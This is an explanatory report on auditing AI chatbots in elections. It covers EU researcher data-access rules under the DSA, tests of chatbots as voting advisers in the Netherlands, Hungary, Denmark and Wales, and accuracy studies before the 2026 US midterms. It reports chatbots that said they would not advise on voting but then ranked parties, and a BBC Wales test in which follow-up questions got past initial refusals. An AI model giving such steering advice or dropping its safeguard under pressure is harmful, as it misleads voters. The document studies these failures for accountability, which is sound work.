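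No applications had been approved by mid-September, which is a poor result for a system that had been running for more than ten months. The coordinator should have decided on any complete application from the first week by late February, unless it had given reasons for taking longer. It is too early to say that the procedure can't work, because the regulators published guidance only after the first researchers had applied, and careful vetting is reasonable when the data may reveal people's politics. But an organisation planning to use Article 40(4) to correct a chatbot's mistakes during a campaign would have no precedent.

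### Public data and private answers

Article 40(12) gives researchers a separate route to data that are already publicly accessible on a very large service. They apply directly to the company, which must grant access without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. They must still meet conditions on independence, funding, security and necessity, but they need not belong to a research organisation, and the provision explicitly includes people from non-profit groups. Coimisiún na Meán tells researchers to consider this route before they apply for vetted status.

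| | Article 40(4) | Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Internal data | Data publicly accessible on the service |
| Applicants | Vetted members of research organisations | Qualifying researchers, including those from other non-profits |
| Who decides first | Coordinator in the company's home country | The company |
| Example | Number of election questions per week | Public posts about a candidate |

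X rejected about three quarters of applications for data under Article 40(12), while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to Bruns's account of a talk. *Art. 40 DSA and Research data access in the German Federal Election* (Rau, Kessling and colleagues, 2025) describes stalled applications, tight limits, poor documentation and technical failures before the February 2025 vote.

Democracy Reporting International (DRI) took X to court over the same election. X had refused it access to data while it was tracking political debate on several platforms. DRI sought an urgent order on 4 February, 19 days before the vote, according to its translation of a court decision. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties organisation, says the lawsuit also aimed to clarify whether researchers can bring such claims in German courts. The law professor Steve Peers wrote in a survey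 updated in October 2026 that case law had not yet clarified whether individuals can themselves enforce the DSA against very large services.

The Commission can enforce Article 40, and researcher access was one of three grounds for its €120 million fine on X in December 2025. *The DSA Two Years On*, a review by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, lists the other two as X's misleading verification badge and its lack of transparency about advertising. The Commission objected that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping (copying web pages automatically). It also found that X had put unnecessary barriers in the way of researchers who applied for access.

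The decision on researcher access shows that a company can be fined for obstructing researchers, but it is not evidence that the Commission will act quickly when a company resists a vetted researcher. The decision concerned Article 40(12), and the rules for internal data had been in force for only five weeks.

Article 40(12) is difficult to apply to chatbots because most of their answers appear to a single user. In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory asked six large platforms for regular lists of their most-viewed content in each member state. AlgorithmWatch says that more than 20 research organisations would have used the lists. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent to such lists. Some of their output is public, such as Grok's replies in threads on X and conversations that ChatGPT users choose to publish, but it is unlikely to represent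 what voters ask in private.

Researchers might argue that Article 40(12) entitles them to send a chatbot thousands of automated questions. Anyone can open ChatGPT and ask when an election takes place, so in that sense the answer is publicly accessible. The DSA's recitals also discourage companies from blocking qualified researchers' use of public data. On this reading, the technical barriers that stopped AlgorithmWatch from automating visits to Google's and OpenAI's chatbots in 2024 would be hard to justify on a designated service.

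OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and that a duty to share public data doesn't require the company to produce new data. The examples in the recitals, such as reactions to posts on public pages, fit this narrower reading better. The objection to X's ban on scraping gives researchers only limited support, because the posts on X already existed. Neither the Commission nor a court has settled the question for chatbots, so Article 40(12) does not clearly permit automated querying.

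Article 40(4) might provide another way, because the delegated act allows a coordinator to choose methods of access other than file transfers and secure environments. An applicant could therefore propose a research account that behaves like the ordinary app but permits automated questions. OpenAI could again object that this creates data rather than sharing them. An applicant who mainly wants to know what voters ask would do better to request existing records.

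### A feasible request for ChatGPT's election data

Once ChatGPT's duties as a designated search engine begin in January 2027, researchers could request data on the French presidential election that spring. They could feasibly study how often people in France asked ChatGPT about the election, what they asked about, and how often it searched the web or refused to answer.

Data on how often voters ask about each topic would make outside audits more useful. Suppose an audit found errors in 20% of answers about candidates and 2% of answers about voting dates. If voters asked about both topics equally often, 11% of the answers would be wrong. If nine out of ten questions were about dates, the figure would be under 4%. An auditor can't tell which figure is closer to the truth without data from OpenAI.

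The main part of the request could be a table of weekly totals for France, with no conversations in it:

| Field | Categories |
|---|---|
| Week | The nine weeks ending with the second round |
| Topic | Registration and voting methods; dates and polling places; candidates; party policies; whom to vote for |
| Web search | Used; not used |
| Result | Answered; refused; refused with a link to an official source |
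| Totals | Number of answers and number of separate users, both rounded |

A table covering nine weeks, five topics, two search categories and three results would have 270 rows. OpenAI could leave out any row with fewer than 100 users to protect privacy. Breaking the table down by France's 101 departments would produce 27,270 rows, many of them covering very few people, and would add little to a study of national patterns. An applicant should therefore request only national data.

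The web search field also has a legal purpose, because if OpenAI argued that the DSA covers only ChatGPT's search function, the coordinator could still approve the rows where the chatbot searched. The applicant should also ask for the dates and a plain description of changes to the model, the search function and any election filter, and for any accuracy tests OpenAI has run on election questions. The study doesn't need the exact filter rules, and requesting them would invite objections about trade secrets and security.

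The table would not show whether the answers were right, so researchers would need to read some of them, perhaps 2,000 chosen at random from different users. If 10% were wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. Reading these conversations would raise a serious privacy problem, because a question about whom to vote for can reveal someone's political opinions, which the GDPR gives special protection. People may also mention their employer, their health or the street they live on, so deleting the account name would not make a conversation anonymous.

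One solution is to provide only the question and the answer, with names and addresses removed, in a secure processing environment. The researchers could grade the answers there and export only totals, although an answer can be hard to judge without the rest of the conversation. They might still recognise someone, but the risk would be much lower than with full chats. If the coordinator found that risk too high, it could approve the table alone.

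OpenAI might well still object. In a related dispute, Google has raised privacy concerns about the Commission's plan to make it share data on searches and clicks with competitors under a different EU law. Crofts (2026), in *Google says privacy at risk in EU ‘overreach’*, quotes the company as criticising "dangerously ineffective privacy protections". That objection has some merit when the data are individual searches, but very little when they are 270 rounded totals.

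A stronger objection would be that OpenAI doesn't have the table, because it doesn't sort conversations by election topic. The delegated act lets a company ask for changes to a request if the data don't exist. The researchers could then propose that OpenAI select conversations that contain candidates' names or common voting terms, which would miss some questions but avoid exposing unrelated chats. Drawing from all conversations would expose far more of them. If one in 200 concerned the election, finding 2,000 relevant answers would mean searching about 400,000 conversations.

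The timing rules out a correction before the vote. If the researcher applied in the first days of January, the Irish regulator's decision would be due in late April at the earliest, and OpenAI could then ask for changes. The study would have to take place after the election, when OpenAI might already have deleted some of the conversations. OpenAI could keep weekly totals for much longer without keeping anyone's questions, so the researcher would be wise to tell the company before the campaign begins which totals the application covers.

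## Tests of chatbots as voting advisers in the Netherlands and Hungary

A chatbot can get every fact about an election right and still recommend the wrong party to a voter. Democracy Reporting International's audits included too few political questions to establish much about this. Testers also have to decide what counts as good voting advice, because no election authority publishes the answer.

In 2025 and 2026, a Dutch regulator and a European civil liberties group based their chatbot tests on voting advice applications, which are websites that match users to parties. Two well-known Dutch applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, ask users about 30 questions on political issues. Their makers have already recorded each party's position on the same questions. StemWijzer ranks the parties by how far they agree with the user, while Kieskompas places the user and the parties on a map with two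 axes.

Auditors can run this process in reverse. They take one party's recorded positions, rewrite them as the views of an imaginary voter without naming the party, and ask a chatbot which party that voter should choose. The expected answer is the original party. The auditors repeat this many times and count how often the chatbot puts that party first.

### A Tisza voter asks ChatGPT

*Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), applies this method to Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026. Liberties published it five days before the vote. The main contenders were Fidesz, which had governed for sixteen years under Viktor Orbán, and the opposition party Tisza.

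Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application, gave Liberties the parties' positions from a draft of its questionnaire. The tool was not yet public, so neither chatbot could have looked up its results. The researchers wrote a message from someone who wants to vote but is unsure which party or candidate to support. It listed Tisza's positions as the person's views and ended with "Who should I vote for?" On 23 March they sent it to the free version of ChatGPT ten times, each time in a clean browser session with a Hungarian internet address. They tested the free version of Gemini the next day.

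A tool that counts agreement would give Tisza 100% for this voter, and another party could tie only by holding the same position on every question. ChatGPT never put Tisza first in its ten answers and mentioned the party in only two. In five, it named the Democratic Coalition (DK) as a closest match, although polls consistently indicated that this small party had no significant chance of clearing the 5% threshold for entering parliament. Arning points out in *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI* (2026) that voters who followed such a suggestion might have wasted their votes.

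| Profile and chatbot | Put the matching party first | Mentioned Tisza | Mentioned parties not standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza, ChatGPT | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tisza, Gemini | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fidesz, ChatGPT | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Fidesz, Gemini | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Gemini's gap between the two profiles is far too wide to be due to chance. The evidence for ChatGPT's gap is weaker. If ChatGPT were equally good at recognising both parties, the probability of a gap this large would be about 3% under an exact test. Zero out of ten is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. Liberties used one wording for this question, so the repetitions measure only how much the answers vary when the message stays the same, and another wording might have brought up Tisza more often.

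The coding was better than in the Bing Chat audit. Two researchers coded the answers independently, and the research lead reviewed their disagreements, though the preliminary report gives no rate of agreement.

### The Dutch regulator's larger test

Five months earlier, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had tried the same approach on a larger scale. It published the results on 21 October 2025, eight days before a parliamentary election. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check* (2025), the authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat with 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament. According to the authority's *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the profiles drew on statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas, and each chatbot had to name its top three parties.

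The chatbots put either the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the overall shares as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

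The authority used the same number of profiles for each of the 15 parties that held seats, so a chatbot that always found the right party would have put PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in 2 out of 15 cases, or 13%. The chatbots did so in 56% of cases. Even if they matched every PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA profile correctly, at least 43% of all answers put one of the two first for a voter whose views came from another party. For the chatbot with the 80% figure, the minimum is 67%. Opinion polls gave the two parties 20% and 16% of the vote, according to Parodi and Sterling (2025), in *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*. Comparing the 56% with those polls would make the error look smaller than it was, because the profiles were divided equally among the parties.

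These minimums do not estimate how many real voters would have got poor advice, because real voters are not spread evenly over 15 parties. If more than a third of voters favour the two big parties, a chatbot that leans towards those parties will be right more often in practice than in the test. That leaning disadvantages voters whose views are closer to a smaller party. The Christian democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB were among four parties that the chatbots almost never put first, even when the profile matched exactly.

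The chatbots recommended GroenLinks-PvdA for most left-wing progressive profiles and the PVV for most right-wing conservative ones, and almost never recommended parties in the centre. The authority calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect. However, the headline figures count only first-place recommendations, so a chatbot that listed the CDA second for a CDA voter scored the same as one that left it out.

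As a regulator, the authority got publicity, but it apparently could see no more of how the chatbots worked than a civil society group could. Its project manager, Joost van der Burgt, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that no outsider, including his organisation, could work out why a chatbot gave a particular answer. The authority warned voters and called on the companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but it issued no orders. The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, said in written answers to parliament that no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable or opaque AI voting aids (Bikker and Heerma, 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). He had spoken to chatbot companies, partly because of the study, but reported no commitments from them.

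### Match percentages and the July version

Liberties also asked ChatGPT and Gemini what percentage of the user's views matched each party, which is close to what a voting advice application calculates. ChatGPT gave Fidesz and DK a score in 90% of these answers, and the far-right party Mi Hazánk in 70%, but it never gave one to Tisza. Gemini gave Tisza a score in 90% of its answers. Scores also varied for the same profile. ChatGPT put one Fidesz profile's match with the Socialist party, MSZP, at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another, whereas a tool that compared views and positions one by one would return the same figure every time.

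The April report analysed only the Tisza and Fidesz profiles. The full study, released by Liberties on 21 July, covers all five parties that had registered a national list. Each profile was tested ten times on each of two chatbots with each of two kinds of question, giving 200 answers. Simon's summary, *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, reports that both chatbots often failed to identify the correct party and that Tisza was the clearest case.

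ChatGPT's result in that case is slightly better in the final version. GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice* reports that the chatbot failed to recommend Tisza to the Tisza voter in 90% of cases, compared with 100% in the April report. If both figures come from the same ten answers, they differ by one answer.

GMX also reports that 96% of the answers mentioned parties that were not on the national ballot. Some of these answers were less serious than that sounds, because mentioning a party is not the same as recommending it. Gemini named such parties only in passing with the Fidesz profile, but they took up a significant part of its analysis with the Tisza profile, and that voter could have decided to vote for a party that was not standing.

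Tisza later won a two-thirds majority, and Liberties does not claim that chatbots affected the result. Before the vote, Arning suggested that the chatbots favoured the ruling party because they gave clear advice only to voters with Fidesz's views. This slightly overstated the data, since only Gemini did that in the April report. ChatGPT recommended neither party outright, though its analysis pointed to Fidesz far more often than to Tisza.

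### Smaller tests in Hungary, Denmark and Wales

A few days before the same Hungarian election, the fact-checking organisation Lakmusz tested whether chatbots would accept a misleading claim built into a question. One question asked whom to vote for "if I don't want Brussels to take away" extra pension payments. Lakmusz's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* reports that Grok repeated false or misleading parts of Fidesz's campaign messages in five of eight answers and Gemini in half of its answers, while ChatGPT and Copilot repeated none. With Tisza's messages, Copilot made errors in five answers and the other three chatbots in one each. ChatGPT therefore did best in this test, although it had ignored Tisza in the other, so a chatbot that is good at spotting false premises may still be bad at matching voters to parties.

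Researchers in Denmark built their imaginary voters from the answers of individual candidates rather than from official party positions. *Researchers*, the University of Copenhagen's summary of their 2026 brief, lists three parties that the models recommended disproportionately often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The Danish result differs from the Dutch one, in which chatbots tended to pass over centrist parties, so the polarised pattern may be specific to the Netherlands or to the chatbots tested there.

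The Danish team also had the models answer political questions themselves, and all of their answers placed them at or left of the centre. Yet the models over-recommended Liberal Alliance, just as the Dutch chatbots chose the PVV more often than GroenLinks-PvdA. A model's own political lean is evidently not enough to predict which parties it will recommend. The researchers gave the models no background information, so the models relied on what they had learned in training. A chatbot that searches the web might do better.

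BBC Wales tried a more lifelike approach before the May 2026 election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Summer's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* describes how journalists posed as three fictional voters and asked six chatbots whom to vote for. For two of the voters, the chatbots generally agreed with one another and with the political beliefs the profiles' designers intended. The third, Lauren, was a lorry driver who rented a flat and worried about the cost of living and the health service. ChatGPT suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru for her, while Grok chose Reform UK.

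Lauren's few details don't determine a party, so neither answer can be called wrong. But she could be told to vote for the left or the right depending on which app she used. Some of the chatbots refused at first, but after follow-up questions all six recommended a party to at least one of the voters. An audit that sends one message and records a refusal can therefore overstate how well the safeguard works.

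Three companies replied to the BBC. OpenAI said ChatGPT could make mistakes but aimed to help voters get accurate, objective information without an agenda. Google said it had designed Gemini to present several points of view in a balanced way and that it told users to double-check. Microsoft pointed to Copilot's citations and said it acted quickly on feedback about errors. The BBC had also asked the makers of Claude, Meta AI and Grok, but Summer quotes no reply from them. None of the three companies that replied answered the objection that a chatbot shouldn't be choosing a party at all. Google's reply is also hard to reconcile with the Hungarian test, in which Gemini told the Fidesz voter outright to vote for Fidesz.

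### How good is the yardstick?

The two Dutch voting advice applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, measure how well a voter matches a party in different ways. Suppose a voter gives left-wing answers to two of four economic questions and right-wing answers to the other two, and a party gives the opposite answer to each. Both average out in the middle of the economic axis, so a map like Kieskompas's could show them side by side. On a ranked list like StemWijzer's, their agreement on those questions would be zero. In a letter in the files of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, a citizen complains that Kieskompas can place voters close to parties they disagree with, especially parties near the centre of the map.

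The calculation method doesn't affect the result for exact profiles, because a voter who holds all of a party's positions matches that party best under any method. It could matter for some of the Dutch authority's 200 "typical" profiles per party, if they departed from the official positions. That might partly explain the figures for the centre parties, but it can't explain why chatbots passed over the CDA when the match was exact.

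Liberties criticises ChatGPT and Gemini for treating the choice as a matter of agreement on values and barely mentioning tactical voting, local candidates or possible coalitions. But in its own test, Liberties also scored the answers by agreement. A chatbot that told a DK supporter to back Tisza because DK would probably miss the threshold might have given sensible advice and still been marked wrong. This doesn't excuse ChatGPT's answers to the Tisza voter, since tactical reasoning would have favoured Tisza over DK even more strongly.

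Few people paste thirty policy positions into a chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an American voter named Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, who asked Claude for links to progressive groups and for help voting tactically to keep a Republican out of the second round of a mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman. Comparing policy positions could not show whether that was good advice.

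I doubt that a chatbot that fails with a complete profile will necessarily do even worse with a vague one, and the Hungarian case suggests why.

A chatbot might well have named Tisza immediately if a user had written only that they wanted Orbán out of office, because news coverage often links the party with that goal. A list of views on taxes and pensions gives the chatbot more information but is harder to match to a party.

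### Why some parties went missing

Van der Burgt attributes the Dutch results to the way language models predict likely text, which makes a big party on the user's side of the spectrum a safe choice. Such a model may also fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues. This explanation fits the results for the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, but not those for Hungary, where ChatGPT favoured a party that was struggling to enter parliament over one that was heading for a landslide.

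The parties' ages are a better explanation in Hungary. Tisza rose quickly after 2024, so a model trained largely on older text would have had far more training data about DK. GMX's final study lists this as a possible cause, along with moderation systems and weaknesses in language processing. Erikson (2026) reports a similar finding by the Dutch authority in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*. Before the municipal elections of March 2026, chatbots recommended local parties, which have less written about them, much less often than national ones. But the Dutch chatbots recommended JA21 surprisingly often, even though it is a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage.

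Gemini mentioned Tisza in seven of its ten answers to the Tisza voter but put it first only once, which suggests that missing information is only part of the problem. Auditors could distinguish missing information from poor matching by asking each chatbot, in a fresh session, where Tisza stands on every question in the profile. If the chatbot gets the positions right and still picks DK, the matching is at fault. If it gets them wrong, it lacks information, and a web search might help. Liberties' list of test conditions omits whether the chatbots searched the web.

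### Blocking advice or explaining positions

The Dutch authority wants companies to block voting advice altogether. Van der Burgt compares requests for such advice to requests for help making weapons, which chatbots already refuse. Brazil's electoral court banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026, according to Erikson. Liberties would allow personalised advice only from systems that meet high standards of accuracy, consistency and transparency, and wants other systems to send voters to official websites or trusted voting advice applications.

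Erikson considers a blanket ban excessive. Voting advice applications tend to attract educated people who already follow politics, whereas a chatbot can start from whatever the user knows and answer follow-up questions. Some evidence supports her. The UK's AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. Feeling better informed is weaker evidence than the learning the institute found, and neither finding is about chatbots recommending a party. Zhu thinks voters should ask chatbots about parties but not let them choose which one to vote for.

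That seems the right place to draw the line for now. Readers can check a statement about a party's rent policy against its manifesto, but not a 65% match that the chatbot has no stable way of calculating. The chatbots also performed worst at this task. If one in ten Dutch citizens planned to ask a chatbot for voting advice, as Erikson reports, the companies can hardly call this use unforeseen.

This distinction is harder to maintain in a conversation. In Hungary, ChatGPT and Gemini often said they couldn't tell anyone how to vote, then described which parties were the closest match. To have any effect, a block on voting advice would have to cover rankings, percentages and "closest match" as well as the words "vote for". Explanations can also steer voters by omission. An overview of Hungarian politics without Tisza would have been misleading even if every sentence in it was true. Such omissions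 are easy to audit, because the list of parties on the ballot is public and anyone can count how many an answer includes.

Limiting a chatbot to party documents might help, but two attempts show that the results depend heavily on how it is done. Wahl.Chat, which a team of researchers launched before Germany's 2025 election, answers from party manifestos and tells users when a manifesto doesn't cover a point. Its co-founder Michel Schimpf thinks this makes it less biased than ChatGPT, but concedes that a determined user can still push it into biased answers. The maker of keus.nl, a Dutch voting aid built on Claude for the 2026 municipal elections, took it offline after complaints about errors in such tools. Heerma told parliament that answers from AI voting aids remained unreliable even under very strict instructions.

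Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a more cautious chatbot, which explains the statements and difficult terms in a voting advice application. Researchers write its answers in advance, so it can't invent a party's position, and the application itself matches voters with parties. The chatbot also can't answer questions the researchers didn't foresee, and people turn to ChatGPT mainly because they can ask it such questions.

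## Large-scale testing before the 2026 US midterm elections

At least seven teams tested chatbots ahead of the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and none could invoke a law like the DSA. No federal law governs the use of AI in elections, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) points out that state laws on advanced AI, enacted and proposed, mostly concern catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and mass casualties. Companies can choose whether to publish anything about how reliable their chatbots are on elections.

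### 151,872 answers from seven services

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American organisation founded by Page Gardner, commissioned probably the largest of these tests from a firm called Dewey Digital. By late October the firm had analysed 151,872 answers with more than 1.5 million citations, according to Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The answers came from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google Search features, AI Overviews and the conversational AI Mode. The questions covered voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races for the House, the Senate and state governorships.

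In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or misstated a fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. If the second group is part of the first, more than half of the faulty answers were unlikely to keep anyone from voting.

The services differed widely, so the overall rate of 13.9% is a poor guide to any single one. About a third of Claude's answers about voting were faulty in this way, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gardner gives no rates for the other four, but the overall rate implies that they averaged about 7% if every service contributed the same number of answers.

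Across all questions, including those about candidates and policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had a clear error or a misleading claim. Chatbots may well be worse at voting logistics than at politics in general, but the study's two rates may not be comparable, because "clear factual error" could be a stricter standard than "outdated or inaccurate".

### Grading at scale

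The error rates come from the October sample, not from all 151,872 answers. Gardner's announcement omits the size of that sample, how Dewey Digital graded it, which versions of the products the firm tested, and whether it used the apps or the developer interface. Gardner promised the full methodology in a final report on more than 300,000 answers, due in early November, but the report does not seem to have appeared by early December.

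Sample size matters most for ranking the services. If the sample held 20 voting answers from each service, Claude would have had about seven errors and ChatGPT two, and the probability of a gap that large arising by chance would be about 13% by an exact test. With 200 answers from each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

The collection was too large to grade by hand in time. At two minutes an answer, grading it all would take one person about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. An auditor with that many answers has to grade only a sample, grade with a language model, or do both.

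A model that grades answers makes mistakes in both directions. It misses some wrong answers and flags some correct ones. The error rate that the auditor ends up with is

reported rate = e × s + (1 − e) × f

where e is the true share of wrong answers, s is the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and f is the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. Suppose a grader catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. A reported rate of 13.9% would then mean a true rate of about 10.5%. A reported rate of 5.1% would mean a true rate close to zero, because false alarms alone would account for nearly all of it. Dewey Digital's grading may have been far better than this, or people may have done it, but a reader needs both numbers to interpret a low error rate.

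The study by de la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) is much smaller and much better documented. In June 2026 they collected 2,400 answers from six models about elections in ten states, in English and Spanish. They first used official sources to write a complete answer to each of the ordinary voting questions. A model compared the chatbots' answers with that text and flagged possible faults, and seven analysts then coded the answers. Analysts regraded 300 answers to check consistency, but the description of this check gives no rate of agreement.

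A quarter of ISD's prompts were leading questions about disputed claims, such as whether voting machines can be hacked. A model coded those 600 answers by itself. Analysts checked 5% of them, or about 30, and put the model's accuracy at between 92% and 100%. Thirty answers is a small sample for that estimate, since even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%.

### Search phrases as chatbot questions

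Dewey Digital took its prompts verbatim from Google's autocomplete, the searches Google suggests as someone types. This partly answers an objection to the Bing Chat audit, in which researchers had to imagine what voters might ask. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) combined 573 hand-written questions with 22 prompt variations, and put the roughly 12,000 resulting queries to 12 models almost daily for about four months. That design can show how much answers depend on wording, but not which wordings voters use.

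Search phrases probably cover the subjects people ask chatbots about, because people ask search engines for the same kinds of facts. Bode and Groome describe work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University on two collections of real conversations, one with Grok and one with ChatGPT. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and users asked for facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for.

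The form of the question is a bigger problem. People often type a few words into a search box, but they may explain their situation to a chatbot and ask follow-up questions. An example from de la Fuente and colleagues suggests that such differences affect the answer, and that voters get better answers if they know enough to ask a specific question. Utah asks people who vote by mail to add four digits from an identification number, but a ballot without the digits can still count if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check.

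Autocomplete prompts also suit some services better than others. People who use AI Overviews type popular search phrases, but these phrases only approximate what people ask Claude or ChatGPT, which might put those chatbots at a disadvantage in a ranking. The suggestions also don't show how often people search for each phrase, so averaging results across them doesn't reflect how often voters ask each question. And because the same kinds of question recur across 63 races, the answers are not fully independent and the effective sample is smaller than the number of answers, as with Bing Chat's templates.

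A list of prompts also doesn't capture differences between users. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, a New York Times article by Hsu, describes a project by the researchers Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III. They were still working out how to analyse their data with enough statistical rigour, so they considered it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. Some of the other teams perhaps should have been as cautious.

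### Error rates from 0% to 90%

In a study published in August 2026, States United reported errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI Overviews and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT, out of 497 answers in total collected in autumn 2025. In its main round of testing, in January and February 2026, the group collected another 402 answers, mostly about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and every factual claim it could check was correct.

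The improvement is probably real, but the count of zero inaccurate answers overstates the chatbots' reliability. Most of the questions were simple, such as when the general election takes place, and the questions had changed since the first round. At least 79 of the 402 answers were bare lists of links, which Google had begun to show instead of summaries, and these contained no claims that could be wrong. States United also counted omissions separately from inaccuracies. When it asked who was running for governor, 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers left out at least one declared candidate, but the group still coded them as accurate.

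States United also asked Google's AI why the format had changed. The reply mentioned accuracy but also making search more profitable, and the group treated this as an admission by the company. A language model is not a reliable source on its maker's business decisions, so the reply is very weak evidence of Google's motives.

The 48% figure comes from a harder task, writing voter guides. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post investigation, analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots had produced for addresses in every US county. A good guide has to identify the congressional district, which determines the House candidates on the ballot. The chatbots named no district in 48% of the guides and the wrong one in 22% of the rest. The Post published its results on 24 October. Nine days later, Futurism misreported the 48% figure as "a nearly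 48-percent error rate" in the subheading of *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026), although the article itself explains it correctly.

Of all the guides, 52% named a district, and 22% of those named the wrong one, so about 11% of all guides gave a wrong district. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest of these errors because they usually gave no district at all. A guide without a district is not much use, but it doesn't send voters to the wrong race. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ each gave the wrong district for more than one address in five.

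Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that most answers about eligibility and when, where and how to vote were accurate 92% to 95% of the time, according to Bode and Groome. By contrast, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found a fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of chatbot answers about elections. Nearly 36% had at least one factual error.

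| Study | Subject of the questions | What counts as a fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | Basic voting facts, candidates | Any false claim | 0% |
| Princeton | Time, place, manner, eligibility | Inaccurate answer | 5–8% |
| Washington Post | House district for an address | Wrong district | About 11% |
| ISD, English | Voting rules in ten states | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
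| IFPG, October sample | Voting logistics | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Washington Post | House district for an address | Wrong district, if the guide named one | 22% |
| ISD, English | Voting rules in ten states | Outdated, inaccurate, incomplete or unclear | 29% |
| Forum AI | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Washington Post | House district for an address | No district named | 48% |
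| Forum AI | Elections | Fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

Much of the difference between these rates comes from how incomplete answers are counted. An answer that correctly explains how to register but omits the deadline would count towards ISD's 29%, but not towards its 12% or States United's error rate. ISD's standard for completeness is demanding, but the risk is real, because a missing step can keep someone from voting just as a false one can.

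Much of the remaining difference between the studies' results comes from the questions they asked. In Arizona, voters have five calendar days after election day to fix a mail ballot whose signature doesn't match. De la Fuente and colleagues found that every model except Gemini gave the older limit of five business days in at least one language. States United found no errors when it tested ChatGPT on Arizona, but it didn't ask about signatures. ISD chose its ten states partly because their rules had changed recently or were in dispute, and its researchers warn against treating their results as typical of the country.

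Three of the studies found rates of plainly wrong or outdated information between 11% and 14%. This agreement is probably a coincidence rather than evidence of a true error rate for election chatbots. The studies covered different tasks, such as finding the district for an address and explaining a registration rule, and each team tested a different set of products.

Surveys of how many people use chatbots for election information are just as hard to compare. The Pew Research Center found that 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The Post cites a National Conference on Citizenship survey which found that two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. The second survey's question is broader, and some respondents may have counted AI summaries in ordinary search results.

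### The Spanish gap

The studies' findings are more consistent on language. From September, Dewey Digital asked the services Spanish versions of four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. According to Gardner, voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Greene also found lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

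De la Fuente and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because they asked the same questions in both languages and graded 900 answers in each. They found that 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish answers. With this many answers, a 16-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, unlike the three- or four-answer gaps in Sri Lanka and Senegal. All six models did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, scored 7 points lower, and Gemini more than 20 points lower.

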